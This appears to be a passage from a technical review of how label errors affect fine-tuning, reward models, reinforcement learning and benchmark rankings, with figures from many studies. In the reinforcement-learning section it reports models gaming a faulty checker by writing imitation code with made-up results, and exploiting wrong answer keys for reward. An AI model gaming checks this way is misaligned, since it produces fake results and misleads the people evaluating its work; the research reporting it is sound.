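Patterned errors harm a model more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. The threshold calculation suggests why. Suppose 20% of login questions are labelled "password" and 20% of password questions are labelled with a third option. If a message is about either logging in or passwords, with probability p that it is about logging in, its label is "login" with probability 0.8p and "password" with probability 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p. "Login" is the more probable label only if p is above 0.57. With random errors spread over many options, the threshold would stay at 0.5.

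The effect of 10% random errors is uncertain. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points, so the true drop could be well over a point. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, although four runs on the clean data differed by only about 0.1 points. The patterned result may also be somewhat too high, because Khan and Misri used the test items to decide which options were easiest to confuse.

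Fine-tuning on clean labels left the model overconfident, but in every noisy run its confidence fell below its accuracy. If 40% of labels are wrong, a model that learns the frequencies in its labels should rarely be much more than 60% confident. Laya's mean confidence was 54%, although it was right 78% of the time. Part of the drop occurred because the training software also adjusts confidence levels using a tenth of the training rows (at most 400), and those rows had wrong labels too. A team that sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person would have to check far more answers after training on noisy labels, even if the model's accuracy had hardly changed.

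The low confidence on new messages suggests that Laya had not simply memorised the wrong labels, but Khan and Misri didn't measure this. They cite earlier image research that found large networks can fit arbitrary labels, but can also learn a task with enough data even when wrong labels outnumber correct ones. Laya had less opportunity to memorise because it started from a trained model and was updated only about 160 times.

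### Noisy rows compared with fewer rows

Khan and Misri also trained Laya on smaller clean sets, which gives a price for the errors in rows. They fitted a curve to the clean results and read off how many clean rows would give the same accuracy as each noisy set:

| Rows used | Wrong labels | Accuracy | Clean rows with about the same accuracy |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1,413 | 20% random | 79.7% | 481 |
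| 2,818 | 20% random | 83.5% | 1,098 |
| 2,818 | 20% patterned | 79.4% | 455 |

By this measure, 2,818 rows with patterned errors were worth only 16% as many clean rows. The information lost from the mislabelled rows can't explain this, because 2,270 rows still had their original labels, and a clean set of 2,108 rows gave 87.0% accuracy. The damage comes from training on the wrong labels, so finding and deleting those rows would recover almost all the lost accuracy. These estimates are rough, since each depends on one noisy run and a fitted curve.

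The errors already in the data, without deliberate corruption, probably do much less harm. A language model from a different family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, which came from the same procedure as the training labels. At that rate, Khan and Misri estimate a loss of 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they are patterned. About half of the disagreements on questions with named options involved the rival option, so the true loss may be between these two estimates.

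These results may not apply to labels from people. The same language model produced the training and test messages, and the screening removed messages whose answer was doubtful, the ones people would be most likely to mislabel. Khan and Misri note that human errors depend on the individual text, unlike their two kinds of error.

### Flipped labels in GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2

A single training run can also be a poor guide to what a given noise rate will do. For *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, researchers fine-tuned three language models on 10,000 Yelp reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", and reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. They tested each model on 1,000 reviews with the original labels:

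| Model | Size | Original labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20% of labels wrong, the losses range from 0.6 to 3.7 points, similar to those in Khan and Misri's study. They grow sharply as the rate approaches 50%, where two-category labels would carry no information. But Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels reversed than with none, which is very unlikely to be a real benefit of wrong labels.

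The researchers repeated the 40% noise condition for Llama-2 with three other random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other chance elements of training. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With clean labels, the same seeds gave between 94.0% and 94.5%. Wrong labels can therefore make the result of training unpredictable as well as worse, and a comparison with one run per noise rate can easily rank the rates incorrectly.

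An accuracy of 27.2% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have stopped giving usable answers, since Llama-2 writes its answer as text and scored only 1.1% before fine-tuning. It is unlikely to have learned the categories backwards, because 60% of its training labels were right.

Which labels were reversed also mattered. GPT-2's accuracy was 75.5% when the researchers reversed the labels of reviews they had selected for their influence on the model, and 82.3% when they reversed a random 40%. Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model gave 73.9%, close to the 75.5%.

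Errors in the text did far less harm. Adding typos or grammatical errors to 40% of the reviews changed each model's accuracy by less than half a point. The researchers also compared how models trained on clean and noisy labels represent a review internally. The representations generally differed most in the later layers, which hold most of the information about the task. They differed even when both models gave the same answer.

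### An audit of harmlessness datasets

Deliberately corrupting labels can't show how much damage a dataset's existing errors do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, tried to measure this for data used to train harmful-text classifiers. They built 11 datasets from five sources. Seven use Civil Comments, about two million online comments rated for toxicity, threats, insults and similar qualities. The other four contain conversations with chatbots.

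Their software looks for texts whose label disagrees with the labels of the most similar texts. It marked between 2.2% and 5.7% of the labels in the Civil Comments datasets as wrong, and between 4.5% and 15.1% in the conversation datasets. The average over all 11 datasets was 6.16%. These are estimates, because people checked only a sample. The software also marks a correct label as wrong if the text is unusual and most similar to texts from the other category.

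The two highest rates come largely from how Zhu and colleagues converted the data. In the Anthropic Harmless data, annotators compared two conversations and chose the less harmful one. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the chosen conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", so any pair in which both were harmful or both were harmless got a wrong label. The software estimated that about half of the labels in each category were wrong, which would mean the labels carried no information. For Anthropic's Red-Team data, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, Zhu and colleagues copied the label of a whole conversation onto each exchange within it. For example, an exchange in which someone said "I just need help coming up with a plan" and got an offer of help was labelled "harmful".

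Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on the original labels and on the corrected ones. The fairer of their comparisons uses only test items on which the original and corrected labels agree:

| Conversation dataset | Labels marked as wrong | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
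| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% | 48.0% | 63.2% |

The gains from correcting the labels are about a point or less, except on the Harmless data, where the original labels were useless. In their other comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of labels it was trained on, original or corrected, and the gains for SafeRLHF and BeaverTails were 5.3 and 3.7 points. Those gains come partly from an easier test, because the software moves each label towards those of similar texts, which makes the labels easier to predict.

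Rare categories gained more. On the items where both sets of labels agree, the F1 score rose from 72.5% to 74.3% for toxicity, but from 37.6% to 51.0% for threats and from 8.3% to 26.5% for severe toxicity. A small error rate among ordinary comments can add many wrong examples to a rare category. If 50 of 1,000 comments are threats and 4% of the other 950 are mislabelled as threats, the "threat" category contains 38 wrong examples and at most 50 right ones.

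The best evidence comes from a sample of 2,000 comments, half of which the software had marked as mislabelled. Staff decided the cases in which the original and corrected labels differed. Training on corrected labels raised BERT's F1 score for toxicity, measured against the sample's labels, from 47.3% to 53.9%, and GPT-2's from 41.3% to 55.2%. Disputed comments make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full dataset, so the gain on ordinary comments is probably smaller.

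### Wrong labels in preference data

Developers also use comparisons between two chatbot answers to train a reward model, which scores each answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A wrong label in the comparisons can therefore affect the chatbot, which is not trained on the labels directly.

Estimates of the noise rate vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that 39% of the labels (125,334 of 321,600) are noisy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhu and colleagues' software marked only 5.4% of the original harmlessness pairs as wrong. The two figures cover different parts of the data and come from different methods, but the size of the gap also reflects the difficulty of defining an error. A method that counts every unexpected preference as noise will include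 legitimate differences of opinion.

Random errors in preference labels do moderate harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports what happened when researchers replaced some of the ratings used to train reward models with random ones. With half of the labels random, the average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer, fell from 0.843 to 0.757. With all of them random, it was 0.532, close to chance. A random choice between two answers is right about half the time, so making half of the labels random corresponds to roughly a quarter being wrong.

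The same experiments included a patterned error, a systematic shift in the ratings, which hardly changed the scores. A patterned error harms a model only if it changes what the model has to learn. A shift that moves most ratings the same way leaves the order of the answers largely intact, and the reward model has to learn that order.

To test errors that vary with the text, Pan and colleagues turned the ratings in three public datasets into good or bad labels and reversed some with a probability that depended on the answer. Without correction, the reward model's predictions of the true labels in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, had an R² of −0.19, which is worse than always predicting the average (an R² of 0; perfect predictions have an R² of 1). A correction method that used a small set of checked labels raised this to 0.34. On the other two datasets, it raised R² from 0.38 to 0.48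 and from 0.65 to 0.80.

Correcting the reward model also improved the safety of a chatbot trained with it. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with the scores from each reward model and tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Its safety score was 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.79 with the corrected one. They gave no score for a reward model trained on the original clean labels, so the total loss of safety caused by the label errors cannot be calculated from these results.

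### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models on problems with known answers. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks each result against an answer key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A wrong key has the same effect as a wrong label, but it is hard to describe with a transition matrix because, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out, wrong answers form an open set without clear boundaries between categories.

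Some researchers reported that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards worked almost as well with entirely wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of the datasets behind that claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. They removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. On three sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than after training on correct keys. Even 10% wrong keys lowered accuracy by 1.5%, and the drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys.

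The wrong keys were answers that the same model had given earlier. During training, the model earned 149% more reward from these keys than from the correct ones, because it could get the reward by repeating mistakes it already tended to make. In another experiment, Zhu and Kang used random numbers as keys, and the model ended up less accurate than before training.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more favourable conclusion with programming problems. For each problem, they reversed the test results of all the model's attempts with a fixed probability. The average score stayed within 1 point of the clean result at error rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these small differences. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

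The two results are compatible because Plesner and colleagues randomly redrew the errors each time the model attempted a problem. At an error rate of 20%, the model gets the right signal four times out of five, so the average signal still points in the right direction, at 60% of the strength it would have with perfect checking. An error in a published answer key is fixed, so it gives the same wrong signal on every attempt at that problem and doesn't average out.

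Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of such errors when people make them. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries, and found that 372 of the reference queries (62%) needed correction. Five models trained on the original queries were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards didn't consistently reduce the gap.

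Patterned errors can do even more damage in reinforcement learning than in classification. A classifier can't change the texts it receives, but here the model writes the answers that a program checks, so it can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that had built-in faults. Random errors slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation program code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Few answers contained the word at first, so the checker's initial error rate didn't reveal the problem.

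Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checking and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Their review also suggests that random errors can do harm, at rates that depend on the model. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

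## What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

Most test sets come from the same labelling process as the training data, so they contain the same kinds of errors. How much these errors distort a comparison between models depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data.

### Errors unrelated to the model's mistakes

Take a task with two categories, a test set with noise rate r and a model with true accuracy a. Suppose that the model is equally accurate on items with right labels and items with wrong ones. Its answer can then match the recorded label in two ways:

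- The answer and the label are both right, which happens on a share a(1 − r) of the items.
- The answer and the label are both wrong, which happens on a share (1 − a)r. With only two categories, they must then be the same.

Adding the two shares gives the score:

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

At a noise rate of 6%, two models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would score as follows:

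| True accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% | 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6% | 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6% | 85.2% |

The better model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 4.4. The formula can be rewritten as r + (1 − 2r)a, so label noise multiplies the gap between any two models by 1 − 2r, which is 0.88 at a noise rate of 6% and 0.72 at 14%.

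A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. The two models still disagree with each other on as many items as before, so detecting the smaller gap takes about 30% more test items at a noise rate of 6%, and nearly twice as many at 14%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

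Given the noise rate r, the true accuracy is a = (measured − r) / (1 − 2r), but the result is only as accurate as the estimate of r. An estimate of 6% from a sample of 200 items leaves a range of about 3% to 10%, so a measured accuracy of 89.6% would be consistent with a true accuracy from 92% to more than 99%.

With more than two categories, a wrong answer and a wrong label often differ, so the second term of the formula shrinks. If the errors are spread evenly over 16 categories, for example, it falls to a fifteenth of its two-category size.

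### One-sided errors

If one category has more wrong labels than the other, the formula also holds only if the model is equally accurate in both. In the invented dataset, 20% of non-bugs and 5% of bugs have the wrong label. Suppose model A finds every bug but also calls 20% of the non-bugs "bug", while model B finds 80% of the bugs and calls 5% of the non-bugs "bug". Within each category, neither model's mistakes are related to the wrong labels.

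| | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Answers that match the label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model A | 400 + 480 = 880 | 788 |
| Model B | 320 + 570 = 890 | 770 |

Model B's true accuracy is one point higher, but its measured accuracy is nearly two points lower. One extra percentage point of true accuracy on the 600 non-bugs means 6 more correct answers. On average, 4.8 of those answers match the label and 1.2 contradict a wrong one, so the number marked correct rises by only 3.6. One extra point on the 400 bugs also raises it by 3.6. Measured accuracy therefore gives the two categories equal weight, although there are 50% more non-bugs than bugs, and this favours a model that is good at finding bugs.

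*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) analyses errors of this type, where the probability of each wrong label depends only on the transition matrix, and links accuracy on noisy labels to accuracy on clean ones. In the invented dataset, a perfect model would still have the highest expected score, because "bug" is the more likely label for every bug and "not bug" for every non-bug. The ranking becomes unreliable only among imperfect models, which are the ones people have to choose between.

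### The ceiling on meaningful scores

At a noise rate of r, a perfect model has a measured accuracy of 1 − r, which is 94% when r is 6% and 86% in the invented dataset. No model can be expected to score higher if the wrong labels are unrelated to anything it can detect. If one does, the estimated noise rate may be too high, or the model may have been lucky on a small test set. Otherwise, it has learned to reproduce some of the wrong labels.

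When a model's true accuracy is close to 100%, most of its apparent mistakes are label errors. At a noise rate of 6%, a model with a true accuracy of 95% disagrees with 10.4% of the labels, and the label is wrong in about 55% of those disagreements. For a model with a true accuracy of 99%, that share rises to 86%.

Making a harder test by keeping only the items that current models fail can raise the share of wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a photograph dataset whose 50,000 validation labels people have rechecked. Of all the validation labels, 11.1% were wrong. Among the photographs that all 66 classifiers in the main group failed, 61% had wrong labels. Only 11% were clear pictures of a single object that no model recognised, which is the kind of item a hard test is meant to contain. The same selection would favour mislabelled items in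 a text dataset, although their share would depend on the noise rate and the models.

### How a worse model can score higher

The invented dataset shows how much patterned errors can distort a comparison. A perfect model classifies all 400 bugs and 600 non-bugs correctly. Its answers match the 860 correct labels but not the 140 wrong ones, so its measured accuracy is 86%.

A second model has learned the reporters' habit of filing feature requests as bugs. It also finds all 400 bugs, but it classifies 100 of the 120 mislabelled non-bugs and 30 of the 480 correctly labelled ones as bugs. It makes 130 mistakes, so its true accuracy is 87%. Its answers match the labels on 380 bugs, 100 mislabelled non-bugs and 450 other non-bugs, a total of 930 reports, so its measured accuracy is 93%.

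| Measure | Perfect model, true | Perfect model, measured | Copying model, true | Copying model, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 100% | 86% | 87% | 93% |
| Precision for "bug" | 100% | 95% | 75% | 91% |
| Recall for "bug" | 100% | 76% | 100% | 96% |

The copying model's true accuracy is 13 points lower than the perfect model's, but its measured accuracy is 7 points higher. Precision and recall don't reveal the problem either. The perfect model appears to miss about a quarter of the bugs, because 120 of the 500 reports labelled "bug" are something else. If a team chose the copying model, about a quarter of the reports the model labelled as bugs would not be bugs.

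The order reverses because a correct answer on a mislabelled item is scored as a mistake. The perfect model gives 30 more correct answers than the copying model on the 860 items with right labels, and 100 more on the 140 items with wrong labels. In true accuracy, it therefore leads by 130 answers (30 + 100). In measured accuracy, its lead on the mislabelled items counts against it, so it trails by 70 (30 − 100 = −70). The same reversal happens whenever the better model's lead on the mislabelled items is larger than its lead on the others.

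### Label errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the best-known attempt to find such reversals in real test sets, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined six image datasets, three text datasets and one audio dataset. Software flagged items whose label disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted the original label. The average error rate was at least 3.3% (3.4% in the paper's first version).

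| Text dataset | Flagged items checked | Counted as errors | Errors with an agreed replacement label | Estimated error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts by topic) | 93 | 82 | 22 | 1.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews by sentiment) | 1,310 | 725 | 173 | 2.9% |
| Amazon Reviews (product reviews by rating) | 1,000 | 732 | 302 | 3.9% |

The error rates may be too low because workers checked only flagged items. In ImageNet, experts also checked unflagged photographs and judged that 16% of them had label problems. But the rates also include many items that may simply be ambiguous. For 552 of the 725 errors in IMDB, no majority of workers agreed on an answer. A majority chose the other category for only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the test set.

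Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 published models on ImageNet, an image dataset, before and after correcting the test labels. The order stayed largely the same on the full test set but almost reversed on the mislabelled images alone. There, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic errors more closely.

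Randomly removing correctly labelled photographs raised the share of mislabelled ones. Under the corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share reached about 9%, up from 2.9% in the original set. Both percentages count only errors with an agreed replacement label. The calculation also assumes that a noisier dataset would have more errors of the same kinds, but new errors might not favour small models as the existing ones do.

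The choice of items could also explain part of the reversal. The software that flagged photographs in ImageNet used ResNet-50's predictions, and the corrected label was always the one the software had suggested. Models that resemble ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on these photographs. ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second, and ResNet-18 is a smaller version of the same design.

### When training and test labels share their errors

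An audit in which people check every item avoids this bias. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports such an audit of a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Developers use the dataset, which has 16 categories including "letter", "memo" and "invoice", to test document classifiers. Seven students spent about two years comparing each page with its label, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted.

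Larson and Leach counted about 10.5% of the labels as wrong: 5.2% were on pages that fit none of the categories, 3.8% on pages that belong in a different category, and 1.5% on pages that fit more than one, which are ambiguous rather than mislabelled. The dataset's creators never published category definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own from the pages they saw, and other definitions would give a different rate. Without the ambiguous pages the rate is 9%, which would limit a classifier that didn't reproduce the wrong labels to a score of about 91%. The highest published score on this dataset is 98.8%.

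The training and test pages contain the same patterns of error. Of the pages labelled "letter" that received a new category, 84% are memos. Another 494 pages contain only a notice that the image is not available, and 375 of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every such page in the test set.

The researchers then rescored their models on a corrected test set. They relabelled 1,166 pages and removed 3,553 that had no single correct category or remained in doubt. The first two columns below use the same trained models, except for Llama 4 Maverick, which was not trained on this dataset and received only a prompt listing the categories.

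| Model | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | Corrected training and test labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Donut | 95.2% | 94.9% | |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| DocXClassifier | 94.0% | 94.1% | |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Linear classifier, text and image features | 93.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| Linear classifier, text only | 88.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 72.8% | |

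The two highest-scoring models lost a little accuracy, and all the others gained. The linear classifier with text and image features, a much simpler kind of model, rose from fifth place to second. The researchers trained it only once, so its 0.2-point lead over LayoutLMv3 could be chance, but the loss of LayoutLMv3's earlier 1.7-point lead is too large to be chance.

The cause is visible on the 1,166 relabelled pages, where LayoutLMv3 gave the original, wrong label on 75.8% and the right one on 15.7%. The text-only linear classifier gave the wrong label on 56.8% and the right one on 34.6%. Prompted models, which could not have learned these errors from the training labels, gained the most from the correction, between 2.9 and 6.4 points.

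Models can also reproduce errors that have no connection with what a page says. Almost every page has a number stamped on it from the lawsuits, and pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label. A classifier given only features of these numbers is right 69% of the time. Erasing the numbers from the test pages lowered the image models' scores by 12 to 18 points on the pages without a single clear category, but only by 2 to 4 points on the rest. In an issue tracker, a project's name or its report template could have the same effect. A model can predict a wrong label from anything in the item that is associated with it, so errors that look random to a person may still be predictable.

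Errors shared by the training and test sets also hide the damage from training on wrong labels. After training on the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% on the original test set but only 83.7% on 1,002 pages from other sources with carefully chosen labels. After training on the corrected labels, it scored 97.2% on those pages. Almost all of the weakness was on handwritten pages.

### Bug reports that are not bugs

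Wrong labels can also affect which items a test set contains. Bug localization is the task of finding the source files that contain a fault, given only the text of a bug report. The usual test data are old reports labelled "bug" and the files that developers changed to resolve them. Asad and colleagues found many reports that did not describe bugs in five such collections, and measured how these reports affect the scores of bug-localization methods.

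| Collection | Year | Reports | Estimated share of non-bugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhou et al. | 2012 | 3,479 | 44.0% |
| Ye et al. | 2015 | 22,747 | 34.6% |
| Bench4BL | 2018 | 10,019 | 30.7% |
| GHRB | 2024 | 131 | 29.0% |
| BeetleBox | 2025 | 19,146 | 35.8% |

The estimates come from a language model, GPT-4o mini, that sorted each report into one of 13 categories based on Herzig and colleagues' rules. The researchers then merged the 12 categories other than "bug". They ran the model three times on each report and took the majority answer. To test whether the longer list helped, they compared it with an existing approach that offered the same model only a few categories, such as bug, feature, documentation and question. Both approaches classified 5,591 reports that Herzig and colleagues had labelled by hand:

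| Approach | Precision for "bug" | Recall for "bug" | Average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four categories | 61% | 98% | 78% |
| 13 categories, original definitions | 91% | 65% | 85% |
| 13 categories, revised definitions | 83% | 88% | 90% |

With four categories, the model labelled too many reports as bugs, partly because some reports fitted none of the categories. One report was about a misspelling of "Transaction" as "Trasaction" in the code. Herzig and colleagues' rules class this as refactoring, but the four categories didn't include refactoring, and the model labelled it a bug. With the original definitions, the model instead missed a third of the bugs. The revised version shortened some definitions and added examples to others.

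Two of the researchers also labelled 382 reports from the five collections by hand and judged 31% to be non-bugs. The precision and recall of the model's answers imply that it classified about 34% as non-bugs. The shares in the first table are probably a few points too high, but the problem is clearly widespread.

For the main experiment, Asad and colleagues used the Ye collection, which covers six Java projects. They kept the oldest 60% of the reports as training data and tested on the newest 40%, in three configurations:

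- In the original configuration, non-bugs stay in both parts.
- In the test-cleaned configuration, the researchers removed non-bugs from the test reports only.
- In the fully cleaned configuration, they removed non-bugs from both parts.

The difference between the first two configurations is the effect of non-bugs on the scores. The last two use the same test reports, so the difference between them is the effect of non-bugs in the training data.

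They tested six methods. The vector space model (VSM) ranks files by how many distinctive words they share with the bug report. BugLocator, BLUiR and BRTracer add other evidence, such as similar past bugs, the structure of the code or error traces. DreamLoc is a neural network that learns from past reports, and GenLoc uses a language model to explore the code. Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is an average over all reports. A report scores 1 if the first correct file is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

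| Method | MRR, original test reports | MRR, bugs only | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VSM | 0.069 | 0.054 | −21.7% |
| BugLocator | 0.341 | 0.314 | −7.9% |
| BRTracer | 0.360 | 0.333 | −7.5% |
| BLUiR | 0.362 | 0.335 | −7.5% |
| DreamLoc | 0.406 | 0.387 | −4.7% |
| GenLoc | 0.493 | 0.469 | −4.9% |

Every method scored lower on real bugs, but their ranking stayed the same. DreamLoc's advantage over the three methods below it grew slightly, while GenLoc's advantage over DreamLoc shrank slightly. The difference between BLUiR and BRTracer was not statistically significant in either configuration.

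VSM, the simplest method, lost the most accuracy in relative terms because it does best on reports that quote the program. For example, one non-bug asked developers to rename a label, "Data Field", in a dialog box. Those words also appear in the source file that creates the dialog, so matching words is enough to find the file. A real bug report is more likely to describe a symptom, and may share no words with the faulty file. Non-bugs made up about a third of the test reports but 53% of those for which VSM ranked a correct file first, compared with 37% to 41% for the other methods. In absolute terms, VSM lost the least (0.015) because its score was low to begin with.

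The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers randomly reversed between 1% and 10% of its decisions in 25,000 simulated versions of the data, and all six methods still scored significantly lower after cleaning. This doesn't rule out systematic errors, though. If the classifier tended to label easy bug reports "not bug", removing them would make the remaining reports harder and exaggerate the drop.

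Removing non-bugs from the training data helped very little. BugLocator's MRR fell from 0.314 to 0.311, BRTracer's rose from 0.333 to 0.334, and DreamLoc's fell from 0.387 to 0.360. Asad and colleagues suggest that DreamLoc did worse because it had fewer training examples. A non-bug can still be a good example, because DreamLoc learns which files belong with which text, and the files that developers changed to implement a feature request are a correct answer for that request.

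This also helps explain why the order of the methods didn't change. The wrong "bug" label put an unsuitable report in the test but didn't change the report's answer, so no method scored higher by reproducing an error.

### Wrong answers in text-to-SQL tests

Reference answers in text-to-SQL tests are often wrong. In these tests, a system must turn an English question into a database query in SQL. A program then runs the system's query and a reference query written by a human annotator, and compares the results. BIRD, the dataset in which Zhu and Kang corrected training questions, is also a popular test.

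In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited 498 BIRD questions and found errors in 263 (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder test, they found errors in 76 of the 121 questions with public answers (62.8%). A language model tested each reference query on the database and reported possible errors. Two people then checked every report, and the whole team settled disagreements. They also looked for more cases of the errors they had found, and for BIRD they included errors from an earlier audit.

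Some errors come from misunderstanding the subject. One question asks about students in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. In questions about Formula 1, an annotator excluded drivers with the status "+1 Lap", even though they had finished the race, one lap behind the leader. A question can also be faulty because it is ambiguous, which was a problem in 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD questions.

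To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu randomly sampled 100 questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48. They changed the reference query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the background notes in 17. Sixteen systems on BIRD's public leaderboard had available, working code, and Jin and Zhu ran all of them on both the original and corrected samples. Scores rose for 12 and fell for four.

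| System | Rank, original questions | Rank, corrected questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The average system moved five places. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.32 between the rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions. With 16 systems, this estimate is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

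A sample of 100 questions can by itself change a ranking, because one more correct answer may move a system several places. The researchers therefore compared the ranking on the 100 original questions with the ranking on all 1,534 questions in the development set. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, so sample size explains only a small part of the change.

Individual cases show why some systems gained and others lost. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. In 12 of the questions it had been marked wrong on, the only fault was in the reference query. In five of these, the annotator had forgotten the keyword DISTINCT, so the query counted duplicates. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. In two questions, it had left out DISTINCT just as the annotator had, so its wrong answers had been marked correct. It may have learned this from BIRD's training data, but the researchers didn't test that.

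The corrections changed the questions and notes as well as the reference queries, and some systems may benefit more than others from clearer questions. When people corrected only the reference queries, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after all corrections, so the changes to questions and notes also had a considerable effect. A language model reviewed the corrections too, which could favour systems that interpret questions as it does, although people made the final decisions.

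### When a ranking can be trusted

Wrong test labels can change the ranking of two models only if they fall on items the models answer differently. Suppose two models score 91% and 89% on a two-category test set of 1,000 items, and give different answers on 60 of them. The first model matches the label on 40 of the 60 and the second on the other 20. Correcting a wrong label among the 40 reduces the first model's lead by two items, and correcting one among the 20 increases it by two. The ranking reverses only if the 40 contain at least 11 more wrong labels than the 20. Checking these 60 labels is therefore enough to determine which model is more accurate on this test set.

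Without such a check, only a large enough lead guarantees that the higher-scoring model is better. With two categories, label errors can't reverse a lead of more than twice the noise rate, or 12 points at a rate of 6%. Few leads are that large, but the guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one model reproduces every label error and the other reproduces none. If the models are equally likely to reproduce errors, much smaller leads are safe. This is probably why correcting ImageNet's entire test set changed the ranking of models so little, even though their answers differed on the mislabelled photographs.

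A low noise rate therefore matters less than whether some models reproduce the labellers' errors more than others do. This difference is likely to be largest between a model fine-tuned on labels from the same source as the test set and one that has never seen those labels. In the audit by Larson and Leach, correcting the labels raised the score of the prompted Llama 4 Maverick by 5.2 points and lowered that of the fine-tuned LayoutLMv3 by 0.2, but the fine-tuned models had led the prompted ones by so much that they stayed ahead. A prompted model that trails a fine-tuned classifier by three or four points on uncorrected community labels may well be the more accurate of the two.

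## Finding wrong labels with a classifier trained on the same data

Checking every label by hand is expensive, but a classifier trained on the dataset can help people decide which labels to check first. If most labels are right, the classifier usually gives a wrong label a low probability, so that label has a high cross-entropy loss. The dataset's builder can then ask people to check only the labels with high loss.

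### Predictions for items the model has not seen

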